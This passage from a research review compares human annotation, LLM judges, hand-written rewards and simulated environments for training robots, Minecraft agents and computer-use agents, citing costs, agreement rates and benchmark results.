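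How much time a draft saves depends on how much the annotator still has to read. Zhao and colleagues' annotators read everything. *SearchAuditor* (2026) uses a model to point out passages where an error may have started, and one annotator checks each of them. Failed searches in that paper average 65,100 tokens (word fragments), so this is quicker than reading everything, but the annotator is more likely to miss an error outside those passages. *Annotrace*, a tool by Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026), drafts labels for one run in three to five seconds, at a fraction of a cent per request.

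Drafts may also influence the people who correct them, so some of the agreement between Zhao and colleagues' annotators may come from having read the same draft. The annotators for *LongRCA Bench* also had help from a language model, but it only summarised what happened and didn't suggest which step was to blame. The *LongRCA Bench* recordings were also much longer, so we can't tell from the two studies how much difference a draft makes.

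Huang and colleagues' tool records whether each label came from a person or a model, and the model can't overwrite a person's label. Badave and colleagues told their reviewers to form their own opinion before reading the model's verdict, but the file each reviewer received already contained it.

### Language models instead of annotators

An LLM judge can also do all of the annotation. Wang and colleagues first tried asking a model about each step and each subgoal separately, which takes about 500 questions for an average recording just to identify the subgoals. They settled on sending the whole recording, sometimes hundreds of screenshots, in one request. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could process requests of that size.

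The table compares two of these models, both at their highest reasoning setting, with a human reviewer. The step scores are macro-F1, which gives "yes" and "no" equal weight even when one is rare. A perfect judge scores 100. The row for final subgoal status gives the percentage of subgoals for which the judge is right about whether the agent ever completed them.

| | Human reviewer | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
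|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal targeted | 98.4 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| Feasibility | 91.6 | 61.9 | 58.9 |
| Progress | 94.1 | 74.7 | 52.8 |
| Completion | 97.6 | 94.3 | 93.3 |
| Average of the four step scores | 95.4 | 82.0 | 75.7 |
| Final subgoal status | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.2 |
| Cost for all 305 tasks | over 5,000 hours to create the labels | $249.60 | $15.45 |

The costs are estimates for the whole set at OpenAI's list prices, without the discount for reusing earlier input. They work out to about 82 cents per recording for Sol and 5 cents for Luna. Judging all 51,200 attempts would cost about $42,000 with Sol or $2,600 with Luna.

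Both models are nearly as good as a person at recognising which subgoals the agent completed. They are much worse at judging feasibility and progress. Sol called the subgoal infeasible on 5.1% of steps, while people did so on 15.3%. Reasoning widened this gap, since the same model without reasoning called the subgoal infeasible on 9.7% of steps.

Wang and colleagues suspect that these two questions are more subjective. A menu option may look unavailable until someone opens the right submenu, and a step that adds both a feature and a bug may or may not count as progress. But the human reviewers scored above 91 on both questions, so subjectivity probably explains only a small part of the gap. Progress labels would be especially useful for training because they could serve as a dense reward, but Luna's score for progress is only slightly better than chance.

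Other studies also find that judges are better at recognising success than at explaining failure. Han and colleagues used a panel of three language models, which agreed with a person about success on 90.7% of 75 trajectories. In *LocalLSTC*, GPT-5.6 Sol had a kappa of about 0.63 with each of the two researchers on whether any label applied, compared with 0.75 between the researchers.

Badave and colleagues found a kappa of 0.46 between their judge and human reviewers. Where both found some kind of hallucination, the judge identified only 4 of the 19 cases of faulty logic that the reviewers marked, and 3 of the 13 references to things that didn't exist. Detecting these errors requires comparing a step with what came earlier.

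A judge's accuracy can also depend on how good the agent is. All seven of the *RideWay* panel's disagreements with the human annotator involved the weaker half of the agents, but with the simulated robots in the previous section, Claude Opus 5 was least accurate on the best policies. A judge's accuracy on an agent is therefore a poor guide to how accurate it will be after training improves that agent.

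### The price of environments and verifiers

Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a task and its grader at $200 to $2,000, and said that especially complex software tasks can, in rare cases, cost $20,000. The agent's environment may cost extra. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of about $20,000 for a replica of a website, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product like Slack. If 300 tasks share such a copy, it adds $1,000 to each. Buyers who want exclusive use pay roughly four to five times as much.

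Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic was discussing spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

An agent needs an environment to practise in whether a person or a program judges it, so the time spent building the environment shouldn't count against the programmed grader alone. It is fairer to compare the time needed to write a task and its grader with the time people need to judge attempts at that task. If the task and grader take $F$ hours to write and each human judgement takes $c$ hours, the grader starts to save time after $F/c$ attempts.

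For the cost of human judgement, Ma and colleagues provide an estimate based on an older dataset called Who&When. Annotating its 184 failed runs took 84.3 person-hours, which at $20 an hour comes to about $9 per run. Applying the same wage to *OSWorld-Pro*'s 16 hours gives:

| Who judges the attempts | Cost per attempt | Attempts to recover $200 | Attempts to recover $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People label every step | $328 | 1 | 7 |
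| People diagnose a run | $9.16 | 22 | 219 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol labels every step | $0.82 | 245 | 2,444 |

These figures exclude the cost of writing the task, which is needed even when a human judges the attempts. With 64 attempts per task, diagnosing every attempt by hand would cost about $590 per task, which is within the range for a task with its grader. But the grader can score the next training run at almost no cost, while people would have to diagnose the new attempts by hand.

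Annotation is clearly cheaper when people can recognise the behaviour in short clips and a reward model can learn from a few hundred or a few thousand answers. At the minimum wage, the backflip's 900 comparisons would cost about $7, far less than even a cheap task for a language-model agent, though this doesn't include the cost of the simulator, which already existed.

Human annotation can take less time than writing a reward function when there are only a few attempts to judge, such as in a one-off test of a finished agent. If nobody will run the task again, there is little reason to spend days making a grader hard to cheat. When a program can't check the quality that matters, such as whether a report is persuasive, the choice is between people and an LLM judge, and people still have to check a sample of the judge's answers.

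A written verifier has the advantage over human annotation when an agent will attempt the same task hundreds of times and a program can check the result. It still requires some human judgement. If an agent fails every attempt, the task may be impossible, so one of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted another person to solve it without seeing the answer. Saving money on the grader can also cost more overall, because a faulty grader can waste all the computing used to train on a task. The company Mechanize estimates that this computing costs about $2,400 per task, which is more than the price of most tasks.

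## What do simulated environments make possible?

A simulator is a program that computes what happens after each of the agent's actions, such as where a cup lands when a robot lets go of it. Most of the robot and game experiments described so far took place in one. Simulators are useful for both human annotation and hand-written rewards because attempts take few resources, can start from the same situation every time, and leave an exact record.

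### Cheap attempts and identical starts

An agent that learns by trial and error needs many trials, and most of the early ones go badly. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* that an agent called VPT first learned from human recordings to play Minecraft, a video game about digging, crafting and building in a landscape made of blocks. It then had about 230,000 hours, or 26 years, of reinforcement learning in the game. Twelve physical robots, the number that Zhai and colleagues used, would have to run nonstop for more than two years to get as much practice, and they would drop many objects in that time, whereas an agent that falls into lava in Minecraft can start again.

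A simulator can also return to exactly the same situation, so people can compare attempts that began the same way. In the Minecraft competitions described below, the judges watched two agents start in the same world. The game generates each world from a number called the seed, and the organisers gave both agents the same seed.

Researchers can even copy a simulated situation in the middle of an attempt, which they couldn't do with a real half-cleared kitchen table. In one experiment, Ryu and colleagues repeatedly copied the state of the game, let an expert program play on in the copy, and showed the agent the resulting pictures as a plan to follow.

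Simulators also let people give demonstrations from anywhere. *Habitat-Web* (2022) connected a simulator to Amazon Mechanical Turk so that workers could run it in their web browsers. Workers steer the agent with the keyboard and can pick up objects, while a server records their key presses and the states of the agent and the objects. The number of people who can demonstrate at once isn't limited by the number of robots.

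### Turning ten demonstrations into a thousand

Many demonstrations repeat the same movement in a slightly different place. Mandlekar, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *MimicGen*, exploited this to turn about 200 human demonstrations into more than 50,000, covering 18 tasks. For most tasks, one person recorded ten demonstrations. The software then produced new ones as follows:

1. It splits each recording into segments that each involve one object, such as reaching for a mug and grasping it.
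2. It puts the objects in new positions and picks a recorded segment for the first object.
3. It shifts and turns the recorded path so that the gripper moves relative to the object just as it did in the recording.
4. The robot moves in a straight line to the start of the new path and follows it. The software then does the same for the next object.
5. If the robot completes the task, the software keeps the attempt as a demonstration. Otherwise it discards it.

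The third step is a single multiplication for each moment $t$ of the segment:

$$G'_t = O'\,O^{-1}\,G_t$$

Here $G_t$ is the recorded target for the gripper, $O$ is the object's pose in the recording and $O'$ is its pose in the new scene. Each is a 4-by-4 matrix that encodes a position and an orientation. If the person closed the gripper 2 centimetres to the left of the mug's centre, a robot following the new path does the same, wherever the mug now stands.

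Policies cloned from the generated data did far better than policies cloned from the ten original human demonstrations. Success rose from 19% to 98% on a needle-threading task and from 1% to 82% on a three-piece assembly task. Training on 200 generated demonstrations usually worked about as well as training on 200 human ones. Increasing the number of generated demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 helped a lot, but increasing it to 5,000 added little.

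MimicGen relies on hidden state, information that the simulator stores but the agent doesn't receive. The software has to read where each object is, detect when a segment ends, and check whether the robot completed the task. That last check is in effect a sparse hand-written reward, but the software uses it to filter demonstrations rather than to train the agent by trial and error. The method thus replaces most of the demonstrators' time with a little programming and a lot of simulation. In one version of a gear-assembly task, only 8% of attempts succeeded, so 1,000 demonstrations required about 12,000 attempts.

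Filtering can make the data less varied than its size suggests. On the same task, over 850 of the 1,000 demonstrations came from three of the human recordings, because the others rarely led to success.

### Simulated teachers

A program can also stand in for the people who compare clips. Christiano and colleagues used a simulated teacher that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, made such teachers less perfect, since people make mistakes. Their teachers prefer clip A to clip B with probability

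$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t^A\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t^A\right) + \exp\left(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t^B\right)}$$

where $r_t$ is the true reward at step $t$ and $H$ is the length of the clips. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with two additions. A larger $\beta$ makes the teacher more consistent, and a $\gamma$ below 1 makes it give less weight to the beginning of a clip. The benchmark has six teachers, and all but the oracle have one peculiarity each:

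| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stochastic | Picks at random according to the formula, with $\beta = 1$ |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer if both clips are poor |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the rewards are close |
| Myopic | Weights each step at 90% of the one after it |

Simulated teachers make large experiments practical because a program answers instantly. A person who takes four seconds per answer needs more than two hours to make the 2,000 comparisons in each run. Testing two algorithms on a single robot with six kinds of teacher, ten times each, would take about 270 hours.

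The two algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested did fairly well with teachers that never gave a wrong answer, but often did badly with the Stochastic and Mistake teachers. On a four-legged robot, the teachers that sometimes skipped a question or declared a tie were more useful than the oracle, which always made a choice.

Real people differ from simulated teachers in ways that the programs' settings don't cover. In *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023), people and a simulated teacher judged the same pairs of clips and often disagreed. In a maze, for example, people considered which way a four-legged robot was heading, and the simulated teacher didn't. The people were the researchers, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. A standard reward model did worse with human answers than with simulated ones, and Kim and colleagues warn that tests with simulated teachers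 can be misleading.

All of B-Pref's simulated teachers judge a clip by adding up its rewards, although Knox and colleagues found that regret describes people's choices better. Because the learner makes the same assumption about people, testing it with these teachers can't show what happens when that assumption is wrong.

Agents trained with simulated teachers sometimes perform better than agents trained with people, and sometimes worse. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 78.6 with simulated teachers and 75.5 with people. Most of the individual results were close, but on one walking task the score was 108 with simulated teachers and 91 with people. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), by contrast, one of the methods did much worse with a simulated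 teacher than with people. Simulated teachers are therefore good for testing whether an algorithm works at all, but a small lead over another algorithm may disappear when people do the annotation.

### When the environment gives the task away

An experiment on human annotation should measure what the agent learned from people, but the environment may already contain hints about the task. Many simulated robot tasks end the attempt when the robot falls over. An agent that gets any positive reward at each step then does best by staying upright, even if the reward has nothing to do with balance.

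Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, cite an experiment in which the one-legged Hopper started out with a reward of about 0.69 for every step, whatever it did. It still reached about a third of an expert's score, because staying up longer earned more reward. A robot that falls after 20 steps collects 14 points, while one that stays up for 1,000 steps collects 693. Atari games have a similar weakness. Agents that receive no score and only seek out new situations often play well, because an agent that dies or gets stuck sees nothing new.

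Christiano and colleagues removed these hints. Their simulated robots carried on after a fall, and the hidden true reward included a penalty for falling, which the agent could learn about only from the comparisons. The Atari games still restarted when they ended, but the agent received no signal that it had lost a life or that a game was over, so for the agent they were effectively one continuous game.

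Removing the early endings also avoids the problem with summed rewards described in the section on comparisons, because when all attempts are equally long, a constant added to every step's reward adds the same amount to every total. When researchers keep the early endings, some of what they attribute to human feedback may come from the environment.

### Four Minecraft tasks without a reward

Shah and colleagues wanted a test in which neither the environment nor a score reveals the goal. They chose Minecraft because people play it with so many different aims, and organised a competition called MineRL BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) in 2021. A second edition followed in 2022. The tasks, with the time limits from 2022, were:

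- **FindCave:** find a cave without digging down from the surface (3 minutes).
- **MakeWaterfall:** build a beautiful waterfall in the mountains, then move to a good spot and take a scenic picture of it (5 minutes).
- **CreateVillageAnimalPen:** build a pen next to a village house and get two animals of the same kind into it, without harming the village (5 minutes).
- **BuildVillageHouse:** build a house in the style of the village, then give a short tour of it (12 minutes).

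The agents received no reward on any of these tasks. The organisers provided human demonstrations, over 600 hours of them in 2022, and a baseline agent trained on them by behavioural cloning. Teams could use almost any method, including scripts, but could not read extra information out of the simulator, such as whether the agent was in a village, even during training. The organisers made this rule because real tasks rarely come with a perfect simulator.

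The organisers retrained the leading entries from the teams' code to check them, allowing up to four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback across all four tasks. At four seconds per comparison, ten hours would give about 2,250 comparisons per task, less than half the number Christiano and colleagues used for one Atari game.

People also scored the agents. A judge watched videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same world and decided which had done better. TrueSkill, a rating system for games, converted these decisions into a rating for each agent. The organisers then subtracted the average rating for the task and, in most cases, divided by the standard deviation. Each score therefore depends on the other agents in the comparison, so scores from different years aren't comparable.

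In the 2022 competition, the judges were Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a quiz about Minecraft and had to justify each decision. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, discarded 417 poor answers and kept 3,049 from 65 people. Between 28% and 44% of those were draws, depending on the task, compared with 80% when contractors judged the first edition of the competition. The agents may have become easier to tell apart, or the new judges may have been more willing to choose.

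### Why scripts won both times

KAIROS, the team that won in 2021, had people label about 82,000 images from the game by whether they showed a cave, a mountain, water, animals and so on. A neural network learned to recognise these things, and hand-written rules used its output to decide what to do next, such as ending the attempt once the network classified the agent as inside a cave with high confidence. The agent walked around using a policy cloned from the demonstrations.

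Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that KAIROS won narrowly. It averaged 0.67, ahead of 0.61 for a team that inferred a reward from the demonstrations and 0.55 for the third-place team. KAIROS owed its lead to a score of 2.81 on the waterfall task and was close to average on the other three tasks. A repeat of the judging might have changed the order of the top three teams.

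The third-placed team, NotYourRL, ran out of time to collect human comparisons for training a reward model, so it generated comparisons automatically. It ranked clips of human players above clips of the agent, clips of the agent above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy on every task, but training on it produced no visible improvement, so the team submitted an agent trained without it. A network can tell a person from a clumsy agent by how smoothly the camera moves, without learning anything about the task, such as how to recognize a waterfall. High accuracy on the labels therefore doesn't show that a reward model is useful. None of the top three teams used human feedback during training.

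In 2022 the winner finished well ahead of the other teams but far behind two human players who attempted the same tasks:

| Entry | Main method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Two human players | | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp (1st) | Scripts and image classifiers | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (2nd) | Copies actions from the most similar moment in the demonstrations | 0.13 |
| voggite (3rd) | Cloning, with some hand-coded rules | 0.06 |
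| Organisers' baseline | Cloning | −0.32 |
| KAIROS (9th) | Demonstrations and human comparisons | −0.36 |
| KABasalt (11th) | Demonstrations and a reward model trained on comparisons | −0.38 |
| Random actions | | −1.35 |

GoUp's approach resembled the 2021 winner's. The team labelled thousands of images to train networks that find caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. Separate scripted routines built pillars, walls and doors, and a version of VPT moved the agent.

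KAIROS had switched from scripts to the kind of method the organisers hoped to encourage. It finished slightly below the cloning baseline but still received a research prize. The difference is too small to mean much, and ten hours of feedback is a small amount, but the competition offers no evidence that comparisons improved on plain cloning for these tasks.

Both winning teams used human annotations of pictures rather than of behaviour. People can label caves quickly and reliably, and a programmer can then script the agent's response. But each new task needs new labels and new scripts.

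### Minecraft agents in 2025 and 2026

Ryu and colleagues tested newer agents on the four tasks in October 2026. They measured the share of attempts that succeeded, so the figures aren't comparable with the competition scores:

| Task | Mirror, without recorded actions | Mirror, with recorded actions | Best 2025 model tested | GoUp's scripts | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 82% | 91% | 45% | 36% | 95% |
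| MakeWaterfall | 36% | 45% | 0% | 36% | 100% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

Mirror, their own system, consists of two networks. One learns from videos of people playing and predicts what the screen should show next. The other predicts which keys and mouse movements would produce that picture. This second network starts untrained, so its early guesses are wrong, but each guess shows what a particular action does, and the network trains on that. After five hours of play, it reached the results in the first column with no reward and no record of which keys the people had pressed.

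Agents can now find caves almost as well as people, but none of the learned methods in the comparison built a pen or a house. Every percentage for an agent is a multiple of one eleventh, which suggests only 11 or 22 attempts per task, so the gap between 82% and 91% may be a difference of only one or two caves. The comparison also covers only systems designed for Minecraft or trained on it, not the latest general-purpose models.

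GoUp's house-building result depends heavily on the measure, because a check for whether a house exists misses much of what people see in it. Its scripts passed that check in 91% of attempts, nearly as often as people, but the judges in 2022 gave its houses a score of 1.11 and those of the two human players about 2.3.

Progress has been clearer on finding a diamond in Minecraft, a task with an obvious test of success. In 2025, an agent called Dreamer 4 found one in 0.7% of attempts. Mirror found one in 5.5% of attempts after training on human play with recorded actions. Without recorded actions or rewards, it found no diamonds in 140 hours of practice, but it made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine them, in 16% of attempts.

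### Practice copies of websites and office software

Language-model agents that operate computers also practise in simulations, but these imitate software instead of physics. For web tasks, developers build a replica of a site, such as a shop or a messaging service, and fill it with invented customers and messages. For office work, the agent usually gets a virtual machine, a complete computer that runs as a program on another computer. The virtual machine can run real spreadsheet and word-processing products rather than replicas.

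Simulation has the same advantages for agents that use computers as it does for robots. An agent that deletes the wrong folder or places a mistaken order does no real harm. The developer saves the state of the machine once and restores it before every attempt, so 64 attempts at a task all start with the same files. Many copies can run at the same time. A verifier can open the finished spreadsheet or look up the order in the replica's database instead of judging success from screenshots.

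On the live web, prices and layouts change between attempts, and an order that an agent places by mistake is a real purchase. This helps explain why laboratories pay for replicas of websites despite the high prices that Barber and Denain report. Models can also produce demonstrations in simulated environments, as they did for Jung and colleagues.

A replica includes only the features its builders thought of. If the search box works but the returns page is empty, an agent can't learn to return a purchase. It also won't learn to deal with expired passwords, slow connections or a colleague's half-finished edits unless the builders included them.

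### From simulation to real tasks

Robot simulators leave things out too. Mandlekar and colleagues demonstrated MimicGen only with rigid objects and slow movements, not on tasks like folding a towel or catching a falling cup. Lee and colleagues gave their simulated robots direct readings of their own state instead of camera images. A policy trained on such readings would need extra sensors or software to run on a real robot, and it may have learned to rely on friction or timing that the simulator gets slightly wrong.

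Mandlekar and colleagues also tried MimicGen on a real robot arm. Policies stacked blocks successfully in 36% of trials and put a pod into a coffee machine in 14%, compared with 99% and 91% for similar tasks in simulation. The real arm generated its own training data, so these results don't measure how well skills transfer from simulation. The real-robot policies also had fewer demonstrations to learn from, and the arm moved more slowly between segments for safety, which made its movements harder to imitate. Still, the results show that a method can perform much worse on real hardware than in simulation, even when its training data comes from that hardware.

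In a simulator, researchers studying human annotation can hide the true reward from the agent and still use it themselves. Lee and colleagues tuned each algorithm's settings separately for every environment. Mandlekar and colleagues report the highest success rate a policy reached in any evaluation, which requires a way to measure success throughout. A team that uses annotation because it can't write a reward has no such measure to tune against, so published results probably overstate how well these methods would work for that team.

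The BASALT tasks have no reward function, so Shah and colleagues suggested testing algorithms with simulated comparisons on other Minecraft tasks that do, such as chopping down trees. This can expose programming errors, but it can't measure whether a team's waterfalls are getting more beautiful. Human judging cost about $100 per entry, so the organisers saved it for the end. Until then, teams in 2021 had a public leaderboard based on a small number of volunteers' comparisons. The final ranking was completely different, so a team that had used the leaderboard to choose between two versions of its agent might as well have chosen at random.

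## Which does better on the same task?

A fair comparison would train the same network on the same tasks with the same amount of compute, once from human annotations and once from a hand-written reward function, and measure success in a way that favours neither. Few experiments do all of this. Christiano and colleagues came close, but they used benchmarks for which someone had already written a good reward function. For most tasks, the result depends partly on how well the reward function is written.

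### Searching a house

In *Habitat-Web*, a simulated robot starts in a scanned house it has never seen and receives an instruction such as "find a chair". It has a camera and can track its position relative to its starting point, but has no map. It succeeds if it stops within a metre of a chair before 500 steps have passed.

An agent trained by behavioural cloning on 70,000 human demonstrations succeeded 35.4% of the time. The best reinforcement learning agent collected 240,000 trajectories of its own and succeeded 34.6% of the time. The researchers concluded that one human demonstration is worth about four of the agent's own attempts.

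That exchange rate is less reliable than it sounds. An agent cloned from a larger set of 80,000 demonstrations scored 33.8%, so changing the mix of demonstrations changed the score by more than the 0.8-point lead. The lead was larger on separate test houses, at 27.8% to 24.5%. The reinforcement learning agents also came from earlier papers, with different networks and rewards, and their scores ranged from 20.0% to 34.6%, so a comparison with any of the weaker ones would have made human demonstrations look far better.

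Comparing the number of demonstrations with the number of the agent's own attempts also leaves out the price of each. The attempts require only computing, whereas *PIRLNav* (Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues, 2023) reports that its 80,000 demonstrations took about 2,894 hours and cost about $50,000, or roughly two minutes and 60 cents each. Cloning didn't save training time either, because the network trained on each recording about 21 times.

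The two agents searched differently. The cloned agent stepped into a room and straight back out in 19.6% of attempts, compared with 9.7% for the reinforcement learning agent. The cloned agent also sometimes turned on the spot to look around, which the other agent did not do. A programmer could add a bonus for each of these habits, but would have to think of them first.

### Carrying an object to a counter

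The result was more lopsided on a longer task, in which the robot had to find an object, pick it up, find a second place and put the object there. Cloning 9,500 human demonstrations gave 17.5% success with objects in new positions and 8.3% in new houses, while reinforcement learning gave 0%.

Both agents trained for about the same number of steps, 90 million for cloning and 100 million for reinforcement learning. An attempt lasted at most 1,500 steps, so the reinforcement learning agent must have failed more than 60,000 times in a row.

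The written reward had these main terms:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Sees the object for the first time | 1.5 |
| Grabs the object, or releases it in the right place | 2.0 |
| Drops the object more than 2 metres from its destination | −3.5 |
| Completes the task | 5.5 |

There was also a small bonus for visiting new areas, which ended once the robot saw the object. The robot learned to pick up objects it came across, but not to look for the place to put them. The reward may be partly responsible. The robot has earned 3.5 points by the time it picks up the object, and it loses the same amount if it drops it in the wrong place, so a robot that doesn't know where the counter is does best to keep holding the object. The exploration bonus has also ended by then, even though the robot still has to search for the counter.

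The 0% result shows that a sensible-looking reward with six terms can fail completely on a task that people complete almost 90% of the time. *Habitat-Web* reports only this one reward design for the task, so a different written reward might still work.

### Why copying the shortest path failed

A program can produce demonstrations at almost no cost by computing the shortest route to the nearest chair. *Habitat-Web* generated 114,000 such routes, with about as many steps in total as 35,000 human demonstrations. An agent trained to imitate the human demonstrations succeeded 31.6% of the time, compared with 4.4% for one trained to imitate the routes.

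The program that computes the routes has a map. It may turn left in a hallway because there is a chair two rooms away, but the agent's camera shows only two similar doorways, so the agent can't learn when to make that turn. The Mario planner in the section on demonstrations had the same advantage over its learner.

The routes also contain no searching. They average 67 steps, compared with 243 for people, and the robot sees about a third of the house instead of two thirds. An agent trained on these routes has no example of what to do when no chair is in sight.

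Ramrakhya and colleagues added a program that does search. It heads for the edge of the area it has mapped so far until it detects the object, and then walks straight there. They matched the three sources at about 12 million steps each, using a newer set of houses:

| Source of demonstrations | Number | Success after cloning | Success after reinforcement learning from an equal start |
|---|---|---|---|
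| Shortest routes | 240,000 | 6.4% | 43.6% |
| Searching program | 70,000 | 44.9% | 51.3% |
| People | 77,000 | 64.1% | 66.1% |

Most of the gap between agents trained on a program's routes and agents trained on human demonstrations disappears when the program also has to search for the object. The program explores the same way whatever it is looking for, while people can guess that a bed is more likely to be upstairs than in the kitchen. Doubling the program's demonstrations to 150,000 brought no further improvement.

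### Practice after the demonstrations

The last column of the table comes from a second stage, in which the cloned agents practised with a sparse reward for finding the object. An agent trained with this reward but no demonstrations learned practically nothing. For an agent that had first cloned all 77,000 human demonstrations, this practice raised success from 64.1% to 70.4%.

Ramrakhya and colleagues tested whether an agent cloned from people improves more only because it starts out better. They took earlier snapshots of the stronger agents, so that all three began with about 48% success in a sample of the training houses. The agent cloned from people still finished well ahead in new houses. The one cloned from shortest routes improved a lot in the training houses, but little of that improvement carried over to new ones.

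Reinforcement learning can also replace some of the human demonstrations. With 20,000 demonstrations, it raised success from 52.0% to 61.9%, nearly matching the result of cloning alone with 77,000. At the rate people recorded them, the additional 57,000 demonstrations took about 1,760 hours.

The second stage, reinforcement learning, also needs a value function. One trained on human recordings would overestimate the agent's chances, because nearly all of the recordings end in success. The team instead trained the value function on the cloned agent's own attempts before updating the agent, and adjusted the learning rates gradually. Without these steps, the agent with 20,000 demonstrations reached only 53.6%.

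A program measured success throughout, and it wrongly counted some successes as failures. The researchers reviewed 592 failures of their best agent and found that in 27% the agent had reached the right kind of object but the dataset had no label for it. Counting these as successes would raise the agent's success rate from 70.4% to about 78%.

### Requests that no programmer anticipated

In house search, code can check whether the agent has met the goal, but the requests in DeepMind's Playhouse are too varied for anyone to write a check for each one. Playhouse is a simulated home full of toys and furniture in which one player asks another questions about the room or asks them to do things, such as "take the tissue roll and put it on the bathtub".

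In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) first trained an agent to imitate recordings of two people playing. People then gave this agent instructions, and annotators watched recordings of these sessions and marked the moments when the agent moved closer to its goal or further away. They made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 five-minute episodes, about 14 per episode. Watching every episode once at normal speed would take about 30,000 hours, though annotators could skip through the video.

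Whole episodes were too different to compare, since one might be about stacking towers and another about counting chairs. Abramson and colleagues instead treated each mark as a comparison between two moments of the same episode, a method they call the inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model. A network estimates a utility $U(t)$, meaning how well things are going, from everything that has happened up to time $t$. Take two moments, with $t_1$ before $t_2$. If all the marks between them are positive, the loss is

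$$L = -\log \sigma\big(U(t_2) - U(t_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If all the marks are negative, $U(t_1)$ and $U(t_2)$ change places. If there are no marks, the loss is a constant times $(U(t_2) - U(t_1))^2$, which keeps the utility steady while nothing important happens. Training skips pairs with both kinds of mark between them.

This is the formula for comparing two clips, with utilities in place of summed rewards. If picking up the tissue roll raises the utility by 1, the model assigns a probability of 0.73 to a positive mark.

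The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

$$r_t = U(t+1) - U(t)$$

This has nearly the same form as potential-based shaping, except that people's marks determine the potential and there is no other reward. So without discounting, an agent gains nothing by repeatedly picking up and dropping the roll unless the utility rises.

During training, the simulator replayed a recorded person's words and movements while the agent acted freely. The recorded person couldn't answer a clarifying question, so the agent had little chance to learn to hold a real conversation. When people later played with the trained agent and judged its work themselves, it succeeded 89% of the time, 93% of the rate for human players. The agent trained only by behavioral cloning did significantly worse.

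Abramson and colleagues also trained an agent that began with the same cloning on hand-written rewards for six tasks: going to an object, lifting one, placing one next to another, naming a colour, counting, and saying whether something exists. It did well on those tasks, but poorly when people judged whether it had done what the player asked in 162 situations taken from real play.

The test put the scripted agent at a disadvantage. That agent had practised six kinds of request in artificial wording, while the agent trained on human marks had practised whatever people asked for. Players had also chosen many of the 162 test requests because they expected the agent to struggle with them. The experiment therefore compares narrow practice with broad practice as much as it compares code with human judgement. But the scripted agent's practice was narrow because its tasks had to be written in code,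 which took considerable effort for each task and produced brittle success checks. The agent trained on human marks never received the six scripted rewards, yet it did better on those tasks than the cloned agent and succeeded about twice as often at placing one object next to another.

### Robots that practise against a success check

Recent robot studies start from large networks already trained on pictures, language and movement. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of one such network to pick up an object and place it in a container in simulation. One version copied demonstrations and stopped improving at about 16,000. The other had a warm-up with 140 demonstrations, then practised with a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1.0 for placing it.

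The version trained by practice and the version trained by copying did about equally well under the training conditions. With unfamiliar objects and tables, the practised version did 42.6% better. It could recover from a failed grasp and adjust when the object moved mid-attempt, while the copying version continued without adjusting. Practice gave no advantage on changes that affected only the picture, such as new textures.

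The demonstrations came from a motion-planning program that probably never made mistakes, so the copying version had no chance to learn how to recover from them. Recordings of people, who do make mistakes, might have narrowed the gap.

Kingetsu, Kurihara and colleagues (2026), in *SynthDemo-RL*, did include people. They trained the same network on 50 demonstrations for each of 29 simulated tasks, made either by people or by a program that reads the positions of objects from the simulator. Then they let both versions practise with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise:

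| Source of demonstrations | After cloning | After cloning and practice |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| Program | 56.7% | 96.0% |

Agents that only copied demonstrations did much better when people had made them, but after practice the source of the demonstrations made little difference. This may be partly because the practice runs began from the same starting positions as the test, while the demonstrations did not. The simulator's success check was also both the reward and the final measure, which favours practice if the check has any gaps.

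It isn't clear why the human demonstrations were better. The program moved jerkily, so the team limited its speed to human levels and recorded everything again. On one group of ten tasks, this raised success from 55.3% to 60.2%, still far below the 97.8% for human demonstrations.

The advantage of human demonstrations disappeared when the task changed. The researchers moved the objects or altered the goal, for example from opening the middle drawer to opening the bottom one. The network trained to imitate people never succeeded on 27 of 57 such tasks. With practice alone, it began to succeed on ten of those 27. When the program first supplied 50 demonstrations of each altered task, practice raised average success to about 97%.

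There is less evidence from real hardware. In *RLinf-VLA* (2025), a robot arm closed a drawer in 8 of 10 trials with a cloned policy, and in 8 of 10 with one that was also trained by trial and error in simulation. The cloned policy copied its operators' habit of rotating before pushing, while the other pushed more directly. Success rates don't measure this difference, and ten trials are too few to detect a small difference in success.

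### Agents that use websites and software

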